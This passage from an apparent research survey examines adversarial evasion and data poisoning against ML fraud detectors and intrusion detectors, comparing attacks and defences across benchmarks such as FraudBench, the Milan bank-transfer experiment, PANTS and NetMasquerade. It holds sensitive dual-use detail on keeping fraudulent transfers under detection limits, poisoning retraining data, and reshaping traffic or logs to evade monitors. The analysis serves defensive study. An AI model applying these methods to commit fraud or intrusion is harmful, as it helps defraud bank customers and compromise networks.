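The attack proposes a change $\Delta^{(k)}$ to the current record. $\operatorname{Proj}_{\epsilon}$ then pulls the result back to within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original record $x$, and $\Pi_{\mathcal{G}}$ repairs broken rules. If the attack proposes an amount of 9,900 and an instalment of 300, for example, the repair keeps the amount and overwrites the instalment with about 329. C2 first multiplies the proposed change by the mask $m$, which holds a 1 for each changeable feature and a 0 for each fixed one:

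$$\Delta^{(k)} \leftarrow m \odot \Delta^{(k)}$$

Categorical features such as card type need a different repair. Models usually store card type as a row of columns, with a 1 under the right type and 0 elsewhere. A gradient attack changes these values to fractions, producing, for example, a card that is 0.6 Visa and 0.4 Mastercard. The repair sets the largest value to 1 and the others to 0.

### What the rules do to the counts

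Besides Lending Club, the benchmark applies these repairs to IEEE-CIS, a set of real online payments released for a 2019 competition, and Sparkov, a set of simulated card payments. The table gives the PR-AUC of a small neural network without defences. The figure in brackets is the average number of feasible records on which the attack changed the model's decision.

| Data | No attack | A | B | C1 | C2 |
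|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 (3.7) | 0.306 (3.7) | 0.105 (2,071.0) | 0.105 (2,832.3) |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 (0) | 0.433 (0) | 0.079 (93.7) | 0.412 (4.3) |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 (0) | 0.626 (0) | 0.440 (17.0) | 0.501 (13.0) |

Protocol B, which filters out invalid records after an unconstrained attack, makes every model look safe. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the attack produced no valid records, so the score after filtering is the same as the score without an attack. This result shows that the attack was bad at producing valid records, but it doesn't rule out a valid attack. On Lending Club, filtering left 3.7 successful records, while an attack that followed the rules from the start found 2,832.3.

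On Lending Club, the number of changed decisions on valid records rose again, from 2,071.0 under C1 to 2,832.3 under C2, even though the mask limited which features the attacker could change. Under C1, 73.2% of the changed decisions were on valid records, which implies about 2,830 changed decisions in all. That is practically the same total as under C2, so the mask barely hindered the attacker. The valid count probably rose because the mask froze fields such as the number of open accounts, which can't exceed the total number of accounts, a rule that the instalment repair doesn't enforce. Once the attack left those fields unchanged, all its successes were on valid records.

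On IEEE-CIS, the same calculation gives about 198 changed decisions under C1, of which 93.7 were valid. The mask cut this to 4.3, and PR-AUC recovered from 0.079 to 0.412, close to its level without an attack. *FraudBench* attributes this to the model's predictive signal lying mostly in features that an outsider can't change. In the Lending Club data, by contrast, the fields that a borrower fills in carry enough of the signal to reverse the decision. A bank could therefore check how much its own detector relies on fields that the customer controls.

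In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) measured how much models relied on features that an attacker could change. They set all of these features to zero, in both training and testing, and recorded the loss of accuracy. For home-loan applications, where they assumed that applicants could change 28 of the 33 features, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On IEEE-CIS, with only three changeable features, it fell from 75.5% to 68.5%. For detecting Twitter bots, it fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so a defender could drop the changeable features with little loss of accuracy.

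The 7 points lost on IEEE-CIS seem inconsistent with the 4.3 successes above. Kireev and colleagues' three features were card type, email domain and device type, all categorical. The benchmark's attack could change each feature by at most 0.1, which for an amount means a tenth of a standard deviation. In a category column, a 1 can then fall only to 0.9 and a 0 can rise only to 0.1, so if the benchmark applies its formulas as printed, the repair always restores the original category and the attacker can never switch from one card type to another.

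Kireev and colleagues let an attacker make such switches at a price. With a budget of $10 per transaction, the attack succeeded on 45% of the transactions that the models had classified correctly. The success rate rose to 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit. These are averages over three models, and the attacker could query each model freely and see its score, which no bank allows. Even so, whether IEEE-CIS looks safe depends on how a small change is defined, and the definition based on price is closer to how a fraudster would think.

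The Lending Club figure should be read with caution for other reasons. The task is to predict which borrowers will default, and most people who default are not fraudsters. Applicants can also choose much of what they enter on the form, while a thief with a stolen card has to work with the cardholder's existing history. Finally, a borrower who asks for less money takes on a smaller debt, so the lender may be right to change its decision, but a smaller charge to a stolen card is still fraud.

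The count includes every changed decision, in either direction, so some of the 2,832.3 may be sound loans that the attack pushed towards "default", which no applicant wants. The benchmark tests on a fifth of a 10% sample, or about 26,800 loans, so the count is roughly 11% of them.

### Defences under the same attack

The most common defence is adversarial training. The defender attacks the model while training it and adds the altered records, correctly labelled, to the training data so the model learns to recognise them. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 19 tested their attack against a defence, and 18 of those used adversarial training or a variant of it.

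*FraudBench* compares it with two alternatives under protocol C2. One is clipping, a form of input validation that resets any value more than three standard deviations from the mean to that limit. The other is an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from a logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network. The table gives PR-AUC under attack.

| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
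|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets. On Lending Club it restored the model's performance to its level without an attack (0.308). The gain on IEEE-CIS is less convincing, because the masked attack had done little damage there and the improvement of 0.041 is not much larger than the spread between repeated runs (0.033 without the defence and 0.023 with it).

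Clipping was very unlikely to work, because the attack moves an amount by a tenth of a standard deviation, and a change that small will almost never cross a limit set at three standard deviations. Clipping does remove genuine extremes, which are often a sign of fraud, and this may be why it made matters worse on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. Checking whether records obey the rules of the data is more useful. On Lending Club, only about one in a thousand of the records from the unconstrained attack was valid, so a program that recomputes the instalment and checks a few other rules would stop nearly all of them, though it would stop none of the records from C2.

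On IEEE-CIS, the ensemble scored 0.030, below the 0.035 expected from random ranking, although the neural network inside it scored 0.412 alone under the same protocol. The benchmark does not explain this, and it is also unclear how an attack that needs gradients handled XGBoost, which has none. The benchmark includes the ensemble as a comparison between models, not as a defence of the neural network. The result is a reason not to assume that three models are safer than one, but it is weak evidence that ensembles are harmful. On the European card data, where the features are anonymous and no rules apply, the ensemble did best, scoring 0.794 against 0.598 for the undefended network. Adversarial training did not help, scoring 0.580.

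A larger benchmark shows how much the effect of adversarial training depends on the model. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, tested more than 200 neural models with an attack that tries a fast gradient search first and a slower evolutionary search where that fails. Again on Lending Club data, adversarial training raised one model's accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 70.3%, and another's from 0% to 63.0%. A third model improved only from 2.4% to 10.4%. A fourth fell from 53.6% to 12.1%, because the training had cut its accuracy even on unaltered loans from 66.4% to 15.6%.

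Simonetto and colleagues also found that, among models with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignore the rules was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obey them. A bank that ranked candidate models by the easier test, using attacks that ignore the rules, could pick the wrong one.

The other weakness of adversarial training is that the defender has to guess the attack. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, trained three kinds of model on Lending Club data against one attack and tested them against others. The attacks changed only features that applicants control. Training against one gradient attack protected well against other gradient attacks but only weakly against random corruption of the inputs. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection and maintained performance on unaltered data. Niewzwaag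 and colleagues conclude that tests against a single attack overstate how well a model would resist attacks in practice.

Only one defence in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues was designed specifically for tabular data. The defender adds yes-or-no features, computed from existing ones by a formula the attacker doesn't know. Genuine records satisfy the formula automatically, but changing one of the underlying fields is likely to violate it. The protection lasts only while the formula stays secret, because an attacker who learns it can make altered records satisfy it too.

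Another recent defence applies to tabular foundation models, which are large pre-trained models that classify a new record by reading labelled examples supplied with it. Djilani (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, gradually replaced those examples with attacked ones without retraining the model, and robustness improved on several benchmarks. Djilani also found that these models can generate attacks that transfer to random forests and XGBoost.

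Much of this evidence concerns neural networks, but banks often score payments with tree-based models. *FraudBench* attacked XGBoost with a black-box method that needs no gradients, and the model's PR-AUC on IEEE-CIS fell to 0.037. However, only 3% of the altered records were valid, and *FraudBench* did not include a test of the rule-respecting attack on XGBoost alone. Tree-based models did much better on network data, where *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) used an exact search to prove that a random forest and XGBoost would still detect at least 98.8% of attack traffic after any change within a fixed limit. Nobody seems to have produced a comparable proof for payments, so the resistance of random forests in the 2020 bank study is encouraging but unexplained.

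### What a change costs the attacker

The benchmark paper lists the study's main limits. Each experiment used only three random seeds, which is few when frauds are rare. The test sample of European card payments contained about ten frauds, and the PR-AUC on it without an attack was 0.683 ± 0.189. The study measured the size of a change in standard deviations, not money. It also treated each dataset as a static table, so altering a payment does not affect the aggregated features of the payments around it. Of these last two gaps, one other study deals with money and another with aggregated features.

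Kireev and colleagues argue that a change to a payment doesn't need to be small, as it does in an image. It needs to be cheap. They define the utility of an attack as what the attacker gains minus what the disguise costs:

$$u(x^*) = g(x^*) - c(x, x^*)$$

An attacker will go ahead only if the profit $u$ is at least some minimum $\tau$. If the disguise doesn't affect the gain $g$, the attacker can spend at most $g - \tau$ on it. A fraudster who wants a profit of \$50 can spend up to \$150 on disguising a payment of \$200, and up to \$1,950 on one of \$2,000. In experiments on the IEEE-CIS dataset, the average successful attack earned between about \$10 and \$125, depending on the model.

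This changes what a defender should train against. Conventional adversarial training assumes the attacker has the same budget for every record, so it devotes as much effort to payments that are hardly worth stealing as to large ones. Kireev and colleagues compared it with training that assumes a budget that grows with the attacker's gain. On IEEE-CIS, training against a fixed budget worked as long as the attacker spent no more than the defender had assumed. Against a budget of $30, however, accuracy fell so far that deleting the three changeable features would have been better.

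The fixed budget did worse on the home-loan data, where it gave little protection against attackers who cared about profit and, with one setting, increased their profit. Training scaled to the gain did better against those attackers and about as well against attackers with a fixed budget. When Kireev and colleagues defended only against attacks worth more than $1 million, the attacker's success rate still fell by 40%, with no effect on accuracy. They recommend this approach when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. It requires the defender to estimate the attacker's costs, but a lower bound is enough because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs.

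Better training can't raise the cost of evasion indefinitely. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, a 2026 study of fake websites, models evasion as a search for the lowest-cost series of changes that gets a detected record past the detector. Each change alters one feature and has a known cost. The minimum cost of evasion stays low as long as some low-cost changes still work. A test that gives the attacker few attempts may miss those changes and overstate the detector's robustness. A bank may therefore do better to remove or verify a feature that costs little to fake than to retrain the model again.

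*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Romano and colleagues, 2023) describes the most realistic test of adversarial training. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. They used about 34 million real online card payments from a payment processing network, with about 250 features that experts had designed for a live system. Fraud made up 1.2% of the payments in the dataset, which is higher than the true rate because the researchers kept every card with a fraud but only 5% of the other cards. Their detector was LightGBM, a tree-based model similar to XGBoost.

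The attack changes the payment and then updates the aggregated features to match, as in the study by Carminati and colleagues. Sums are easy to update, but changes in timing are harder to account for, because moving a payment later may change which earlier payments fall within the past hour or day. Recomputing every feature for each attempted attack would take too long, so Melo and colleagues trained separate models to estimate the new values and dropped the features that these models estimated badly. Dropping them did not significantly reduce the detector's accuracy.

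The researchers set the attacker's costs after interviewing fraud experts, on a scale where making every change at its largest costs 100 in total. Disguising the network connection costs 3, faking a location costs 4, changing the timing costs up to 18, and changing the amount costs up to 26. Switching to a completely different card costs 49, but it also resets the card's history, which made it one of the two most effective changes. The researchers call these numbers illustrative, but they reflect a fraudster's expenses better than standard deviations can. They also suggest that the aggregated features protect a bank mainly by forcing the attacker to buy more cards.

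Melo and colleagues measured how well the detector ranks payments when the bank flags at most 1% of the genuine ones. Moderate attacks lowered the undefended model's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones made it no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage, but the trained models did 4% to 7% worse on ordinary fraud, and those trained against the strongest attacks lost the most.

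Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how many fraudsters adapt to the detector. If it saves 30% on payments from fraudsters who adapt and loses 4% to 7% on the rest, it gives a net saving only when adaptive attackers commit at least 12% to 19% of frauds. Melo and colleagues had no data on that share. For future work, they suggest testing a trained model on a period when fraudsters are known to have changed their methods.

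## How attackers corrupt the data a detector learns from

When a fraudulent payment gets past the detector and nobody reports it, the bank treats it as genuine and trains the next version of the detector on it. A thief who keeps stealing from the same account can exploit this to make larger thefts look normal. This form of poisoning requires no access to the bank's databases, because the bank itself adds the payments to its training data.

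### How a missed fraud becomes a genuine example

Banks retrain their detectors because customers' habits and fraudsters' methods change over time, which researchers call concept drift.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, use the system at Worldline to describe where the labels for retraining come from. Investigators' verdicts arrive quickly but cover few payments. Cardholders' disputes arrive later, depending on how often people read their statements and how long the paperwork takes. All other payments stay unlabelled for a set period, such as a month, and then count as genuine by default. Most "genuine" examples are therefore payments that nobody complained about, some of which are frauds.

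The investigators can't correct this, because the detector's scores largely determine which payments they see. If the model gives a type of fraud low scores, no investigator labels it, and the model goes on giving it low scores. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who always investigate the highest-scoring claims can distort what their models learn. False alarms can also go uncorrected. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) notes that nobody finds out whether a payment the system classified as fraud was genuine.

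Labels also arrive late. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a study of online platforms, found that reliable fraud labels took weeks to months to arrive and were systematically incomplete. Measured delays tend to be shorter than the true delays, because researchers can count only the reports that have come in. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), for example, measures delays for payments made in April and May 2026 using the labels available in October.

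Until the labels arrive, a bank can only watch for payments that look different from earlier ones. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested such monitoring by adding artificial drift to the IEEE-CIS payments and withholding the labels for 30 to 180 days. The monitor always detected drift that changed the features of the payments. It missed drift that changed only which payments were fraudulent, as any monitor without labels would. A thief who copies the customer's habits causes something close to this second kind of drift. A thief who slowly raises the amounts changes the features, but so does a customer who spends more after a pay rise.

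Malware detectors can have the opposite weakness. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), the defender retrains the detector on the samples that look least like earlier data, so an attacker may want their samples to look unusual.

### A customer profile that moves with the thief

Suppose a customer makes five payments a fortnight, averaging €100 with a standard deviation of €20. A thief with access to the account also makes five payments a fortnight, each for the highest amount the bank lets through. Every fortnight, the bank recalculates the customer's profile from the last ten payments.

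The table compares two rules. One flags any payment more than €60 above the average, and the other flags any payment more than three standard deviations above it. Both limits start at €160.

| Fortnight | Limit at €60 above average | Limit at three standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €160 | €160 |
| 2 | €190 | €229 |
| 3 | €205 | €364 |
| 4 | €213 | €629 |
| 5 | €216 | €1,160 |

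Under the first rule, the limit never reaches €220 because the customer's payments keep the average down. Under the second, the thief's payments raise both the average and the standard deviation, so the limit rises by more each fortnight.

A trained classifier is harder to move, since it learns from thousands of customers and weighs many features together.

### The Milan experiment

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues tested whether a thief could do something similar to a trained classifier. They knew of no earlier study of poisoning in fraud detection. Three of them had also worked on the 2020 evasion study by Carminati and colleagues, and the new attack uses the same kind of surrogate model to filter payments.

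The researchers used transfers from an Italian bank. They trained the detectors on data from 2014–15, which contained about 476,000 transfers by 58,508 customers, including synthetic frauds the researchers had added, and gave the attacker data from 2012–13. They attacked six detectors: a random forest, XGBoost, a neural network, a logistic regression, a support vector machine (here one that separates fraud from genuine payments with a single flat boundary) and an active-learning system that included the random forest. Each simulated attack targeted 30 customers over two months, while the bank retrained its detector every week or every two weeks.

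All the attackers could see their victims' past payments and make transfers in the victims' names. Here the grey-box attacker also knew the detector's features and the bank's retraining schedule.

The attack runs in rounds:

1. The attacker studies the victim's payments and drafts transfers with amounts and times that fit the victim's habits.
2. The surrogate scores each draft. If it objects, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again, and gives up once the payment is no longer worth making. With limited knowledge, the surrogate rejected about nine drafts in ten.
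3. The attacker sends the remaining transfers. If the detector flags one, the bank freezes the account and the attacker loses that victim.
4. Transfers that pass enter the bank's data as genuine. The attacker waits for the next retraining, then starts again with larger or more frequent transfers.

The attacker aims to move the decision boundary, which separates the payments the model classifies as fraudulent from those it classifies as genuine. A missed fraud lies just on the genuine side. Retraining the model on it as a genuine example should push the boundary outwards in that region, so that a slightly larger transfer also passes.

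The table shows the total stolen from the 30 victims, in thousands of euros, with retraining every two weeks. The ranges cover three strategies, which differ in how fast the attacker raises the amounts.

| Detector | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42–65 | 65–105 | 265–347 |
| Active learning | 47–63 | 51–60 | 213–328 |
| XGBoost | 147–265 | 117–190 | 363–468 |
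| Neural network | 218–309 | 253–310 | 461–555 |
| Logistic regression | 231–300 | 188–388 | 362–871 |
| Support vector machine | 187–350 | 206–305 | 836–1,029 |

The random forest resisted poisoning better than most models, as it had resisted evasion in the evasion studies. Knowing the features and the retraining schedule consistently helped attackers only against the random forest. Attackers usually earned the most with the fastest strategy.

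These detectors also raised more alerts than many banks could check. They flagged 4% to 9% of genuine transfers, while Carminati and colleagues had assumed that a bank could inspect about 1% of all transactions. A detector that flagged fewer transfers would probably have allowed larger losses.

### How much of the loss came from poisoning

The amount stolen grew by 21% to 128% a week on average when the attacker had limited knowledge. The attacker planned to increase the amounts anyway, so this growth doesn't prove that the detector's decision boundary moved.

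The attacks poisoned very few payments. The shares Paladini and colleagues report work out at about 55 to 114 successful frauds per limited-knowledge attack, or at most 0.024% of the dataset. Lunghi and colleagues had doubted that fraudsters could inject enough transactions to matter, and so few examples probably had little effect on how the model treats customers in general. They could still affect how it treats payments like those of the victims, especially because the bank gave recent payments more weight in training.

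A simpler explanation is also possible. The aggregated features leave out only known frauds, so every missed fraud immediately changes the victim's averages, much as in the invented example, even if the bank never retrains. Paladini and colleagues did not test a detector that was never retrained, so their results can't separate this effect from that of retraining. Retraining weekly instead of fortnightly made no substantial difference in most cases, which suggests that changes to the customer's profile caused much of the damage. The exception was the neural network under white-box attack, where weekly retraining nearly doubled the losses, to between €729,000 and €914,000.

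An attacker who can change labels can do much more damage. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), poisoning cut an insurance-fraud model's recall from 88% to 47%. *When AI Meets Wall Street* reports that the attacker flipped 5% of the labels, about 200 times the largest share of poisoned payments in the limited-knowledge attacks in Milan. At a bank, this would take an insider or a break-in, because an outside fraudster can't choose the label on a payment.

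Research on gradual poisoning remains scarce. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* lists it as a subject for future work and gives fraud detection as an example of a system that learns continuously.

### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence called adversarial data augmentation. The bank takes random genuine transfers and keeps the amount and time, since a careful thief would imitate those. It replaces details that are harder to copy, such as the recipient's account and the network connection, and recalculates the aggregated features. It then tests the altered transfers on a first version of the detector, labels the ones that go undetected as fraud, adds them to the training data, and trains the final detector. The bank repeats this at every retraining.

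The table gives the average loss, in thousands of euros, across the three strategies with the defence in place, and the change from the average without it.

| Detector | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4 (−93%) | 14 (−83%) | 89 (−70%) |
| Active learning | 49 (−6%) | 25 (−56%) | 207 (−24%) |
| XGBoost | 1 (−99%) | 0 (−100%) | 102 (−76%) |
| Neural network | 114 (−57%) | 97 (−65%) | 326 (−35%) |
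| Logistic regression | 63 (−75%) | 87 (−72%) | 295 (−56%) |
| Support vector machine | 25 (−91%) | 36 (−86%) | 247 (−73%) |

XGBoost gained the most and stopped the grey-box attack completely. The active-learning system gained the least, and in one black-box setting its losses rose by 32%.

The defence works mainly by blocking the first theft. Once an attacker got past it, the detectors were much worse at catching the later, larger transfers. The defence also increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. With an 83% increase, a detector that flagged 5% of genuine transfers would flag about 9%.

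The results may overstate how well the defence works, because Paladini and colleagues built it with their own attack in mind. The white-box attacker knew the defended model but still chose amounts and times by the same method. The researchers leave attackers who adapt their method to the defence for future work.

Two existing defences did not help consistently. The first removes outliers from the training data, but the attacker had made these frauds resemble the victim's own payments, so they were not outliers. The second, adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method, prepares a model for a different kind of change.

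*CatBack* (2025) reports that outlier detection similarly failed against another attack on tabular data. On one dataset, a common method called Isolation Forest found none of the 520 poisoned records. A second method, DBSCAN, found 94 of them but also flagged more than half of the clean records.

### Disputes, slow retraining and exposure

The Milan simulation does not model customers who notice that their money is gone. It assumes that a victim is safe only if the detector flags a payment. In the worst white-box case, the average victim lost about €34,000 in two months without reporting the loss.

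A follow-up thesis, Ventura's *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, makes this assumption harder to accept. Ventura combined several models into a better surrogate and attacked 15 customers over up to eight weeks. With full knowledge and a cautious strategy, the attacker stole between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million through transfers within Italy, or roughly €65,000 to €167,000 per victim. Many customers would call the bank long before losing that much. When the attacker had only partial knowledge, the detectors caught the attack in at most half of cases.

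Dal Pozzolo and colleagues report that investigators typically check all the recent transactions on a compromised card, so a single dispute can lead them to correct many of the false labels introduced by poisoning.

Waiting longer before training on new payments also helps. The Milan detectors learned from unflagged transfers at the next retraining, at most one or two weeks later. If a bank waits a month before it counts undisputed payments as genuine, a fraud from the first week doesn't enter the training data until about the fifth week, so the attacker has much less time to benefit from it in a two-month attack.

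However, waiting also makes the detector slower to learn about new frauds and legitimate changes in customers' behaviour. It doesn't protect the customer's profile if the bank updates the aggregated features immediately. Solozobov notes that financial institutions also have to validate a new model before they use it, so many of them may retrain less often than the simulated bank did.

A long attack also requires continued access to the account, and every transfer is another chance to be caught. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the detector eventually caught the fraud against 53% to 91% of victims, and the median time to a detected fraud was about 3 to 16 days.

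A bank can also look for poisoned payments by investigating a random sample of approved payments. Because the sample is random, a payment with a low score is as likely to be checked as any other. Phoning customers about 1% of approved payments would give the bank a 42% chance of checking at least one poisoned payment if there were 55, and a 68% chance if there were 114. At the volume in the Milan data, this would take about 1,700 calls in two months, and a call that found a poisoned payment might expose only one of the 30 accounts.

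*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) also proposes random audits, but to decide when a bank has enough evidence to let software approve or block payments on its own. Deng proves that past labels can't guarantee the current error rate unless the bank assumes some limit on how fast fraud changes. Without that assumption, the observed data could be the same whether none or all of the automatically approved payments were fraudulent.

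In tests on three public datasets with simulated audits, Deng's method automated 67% to 84% of decisions, but staff still had to review 24% to 46% of all events. Most banks could not review nearly that large a share. Cutting back on audits does not easily solve this, because evidence then builds up more slowly and more payments must go to analysts in the meantime.

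## How intrusion detectors are evaded

An intruder in a bank's network has to get past detectors that monitor traffic, program activity and user behaviour. As with payments, an altered record helps only if real activity could produce it, because the intruder can't edit the detector's inputs. The intruder has to change what happens on the network or the machine while keeping the attack working.

### What the detectors measure

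A network detector inspects the traffic between machines, which travels in packets. The packets of one exchange between two machines form a flow. Some detectors search packet contents for known attack patterns, but encryption hides the contents. Many learned detectors therefore use statistics that encryption leaves visible, such as packet sizes and the delays between packets.

A host detector reads the logs of one machine, which record the programs that ran, the files they opened and the connections they made. Researchers often arrange these records as a provenance graph, in which the nodes are processes (running programs), files and connections, and the edges are events, such as a process reading a file. The detector scores how far new activity departs from the graph of normal activity.

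A user-behaviour detector, often sold as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), builds a baseline for each account from its usual hours, locations and number of requests. This baseline serves much the same purpose as a cardholder's aggregated features.

### Why the attacker must change real traffic

Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, set out the problem for network traffic. The classifier usually doesn't read packets directly. Another program first computes features from them, and an evasion attack succeeds if

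$$f(\phi(\delta(p))) \neq f(\phi(p))$$

Here $p$ is the original sequence of packets, $\delta$ is the change the attacker makes to it, $\phi$ computes the features, and $f$ is the classifier. An image-style attack skips $\delta$ and sets the features directly, so it risks producing impossible values, as it does with payments. For example, if 11 packets arrive over ten seconds, the average gap between them is one second. No real flow could have the same count and duration but an average gap of 0.2 seconds, yet a feature vector could contain those values. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) calls this difficulty problem-space mapping and notes that it also hinders poisoning.

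Altering traffic to evade a detector may make it useless to the attacker, even if the altered traffic is technically possible. In Jin and Apostolaki's example, someone delays the packets of an internet call until the traffic resembles web browsing. This fools the classifier, but nobody can hold a conversation on the call. Similarly, a flood of traffic meant to overload a server fails if the sender slows it to a normal rate.

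The tool PANTS alters network traffic to fool classifiers while keeping the packet sequence valid, within the attacker's power and fit for its purpose. A standard attack algorithm proposes a change, and a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical rules, looks for a nearby sequence that meets these conditions. When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifiers, PANTS succeeded in a median of 35% of cases, well ahead of two earlier methods. The targets were general traffic classifiers, such as one that separates online games from other traffic, so the figure doesn't measure how often intruders would escape a security detector.

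Adversarial examples are also more useful for defence when they follow the rules of real traffic. Training on PANTS's examples made the classifiers 52.7% more robust without reducing their accuracy. Training on examples that no real traffic could produce reduced accuracy and added little robustness.

### Reshaping network traffic

The most successful recent attack on network detectors needs no knowledge of the model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, assume an outside attacker whose traffic must pass through a detector at the victim's connection to the internet. The detector drops traffic it classifies as malicious and forwards the rest. The attacker can send harmless test traffic with the same packet sizes and timing as the planned attack to see whether a reply comes back.

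The NetMasquerade system disguises malicious traffic in two stages. First, the researchers hide some packet sizes and delays in public recordings of internet traffic, and a model called Traffic-BERT learns to fill the gaps with values that ordinary traffic would have. Then a reinforcement-learning agent chooses which parts of a malicious flow to change, and Traffic-BERT supplies the new values. The agent is rewarded if the altered flow gets past the detector and penalized for straying far from the original or weakening the attack.

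Liu and colleagues tested the system against six detectors in 80 scenarios, which included both high-volume and stealthy attacks. They report an average success rate of over 96.65%, with at most ten modification steps in any scenario. Some of the detectors had been designed to resist evasion, and one kind came with a mathematical guarantee. Jin and Apostolaki explain that such a guarantee may not help, because it may cover only small changes to the features and a single dummy packet can cause a larger change.

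NetMasquerade succeeded far more often with no knowledge of the classifier than PANTS did with full knowledge. The two studies attacked different classifiers, which may account for much of the gap. They also enforced their limits differently: PANTS rejects any flow that breaks a rule, while NetMasquerade only penalizes its agent for weakening the attack. Jin and Apostolaki object that an earlier reinforcement-learning method could not guarantee that its altered traffic still worked as intended, and a penalty gives weaker assurance of this than a solver does.

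The attack also depends heavily on feedback. If a detector only raised alerts for analysts and let all traffic through, the attacker would learn nothing from a reply. Liu and colleagues assume that the detector drops packets without blocking their source, because one address may serve many legitimate users. If a bank did block the source, the attacker would lose an address with each failed test, much as a fraudster loses a card when a payment is declined. The detectors in the study ignored packet contents and were placed at the edge of the network, so the results provide little evidence about an intruder who is already inside.

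### Imitating normal programs

Wagner and Soto described mimicry attacks on host detectors in 2002. The attacker surrounds malicious activity with actions that normal programs perform, so that the overall record looks ordinary. *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to detectors based on provenance graphs.

*ProvAgent* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker adds normal activity to the attack's part of the graph, so that the surroundings of a malicious node resemble those of a harmless one. Suppose a detector judges a graph by its share of unusual events, and an attack produces 100 unusual events in a graph of 200. Adding 1,800 ordinary events lowers that share from 50% to 5% without removing any step of the attack.

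StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector, three well-known research detectors, were all highly vulnerable. *SoK* (2026), a review of host-based intrusion detection, also cites a study in which mimicry got past every graph-based detector tested without changing the attack's effect. The attacker needs no access to the model's gradients, but must already be able to run programs on the machine and know what normal activity there looks like. *Marlin* (2024) mentions a later attack, ProvNinja, which builds on the same idea to make stealthy attacks harder to notice.

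Newer detectors have done better against the attack of Goyal and colleagues. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) tested the ProvFusion detector by adding 1,000 to 5,000 camouflage edges. ProvFusion scores each node by its attributes, its place in the graph and its causal links. Seven tests based on these scores vote, and four votes raise an alert. The added edges modestly reduced the detector's Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, but did not hide the malicious activity. Adding harmless events elsewhere in the graph does little to disguise a node that the detector scores separately.

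ProvFusion's votes are less useful for ranking alerts. In a published sample of its decisions, all six malicious nodes received five votes, while one harmless node received five and another received six. An analyst who started with the highest vote count would investigate a false alarm first.

ProvAgent, the detector from the paper of the same name, learns what each kind of process normally does and how much that behaviour varies, so added activity that doesn't fit a process can make that process look more suspicious. ProvAgent's developers ran the published attack code on E3-CADETS, a public recording of host activity that includes attacks, and found that detection remained stable.

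Both tests reused an attack designed for older detectors. An attacker who knew how ProvAgent worked would choose additions that fit the process in question, and neither test measured how well the detectors would perform against such an attack.

Mimicry leaves the logs accurate, since the added events really happened. *SoK* distinguishes it from deleting or falsifying records, which can mislead even a detector that analyzes the logs flawlessly. Other observations can sometimes reveal a missing event, but most detectors of this kind assume that the attacker can't tamper with the logs.

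### Using legitimate accounts and tools

An intruder with a stolen password can log in as an employee and use the programs that administrators use every day. Few of these actions are suspicious in themselves. Fixed rules help only to a degree. *SoK* cites an analysis of public rules in Sigma, a shared format for detection rules, which found that attackers could evade many of them by making small changes to a command or to a process's attributes.

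User-behaviour detectors are meant to notice when an account stops behaving like its owner. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) tested one for Amazon's cloud service in four attack scenarios and reports an average detection rate of 91.0%. The detector caught 92.0% of attacks with stolen credentials, where the intruder found it hard to hide a foreign address, odd hours and a faster pace at once. It also caught 96.0% of attackers who kept their requests below simple rate limits, because they still made requests faster than the account's owner.

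The detection rate was lowest, at 83.9%, when the attacker imitated the user's behaviour. The detector missed 45 of about 280 such attempts (the total is calculated from the detection rate). All 45 occurred in the first seven days of the user's baseline, when the detector had too little history to distinguish a careful intruder from a new employee with slightly unusual habits.

The detector therefore caught every imitator after the first week. A full baseline may be very hard to imitate, or the simulated attackers may not have been very good at it. An intruder who has watched an employee's account for a month might do better. The study's estimate that further changes would reduce the share of missed imitators to below 8% comes from re-examining the same 45 cases, not from a new test.

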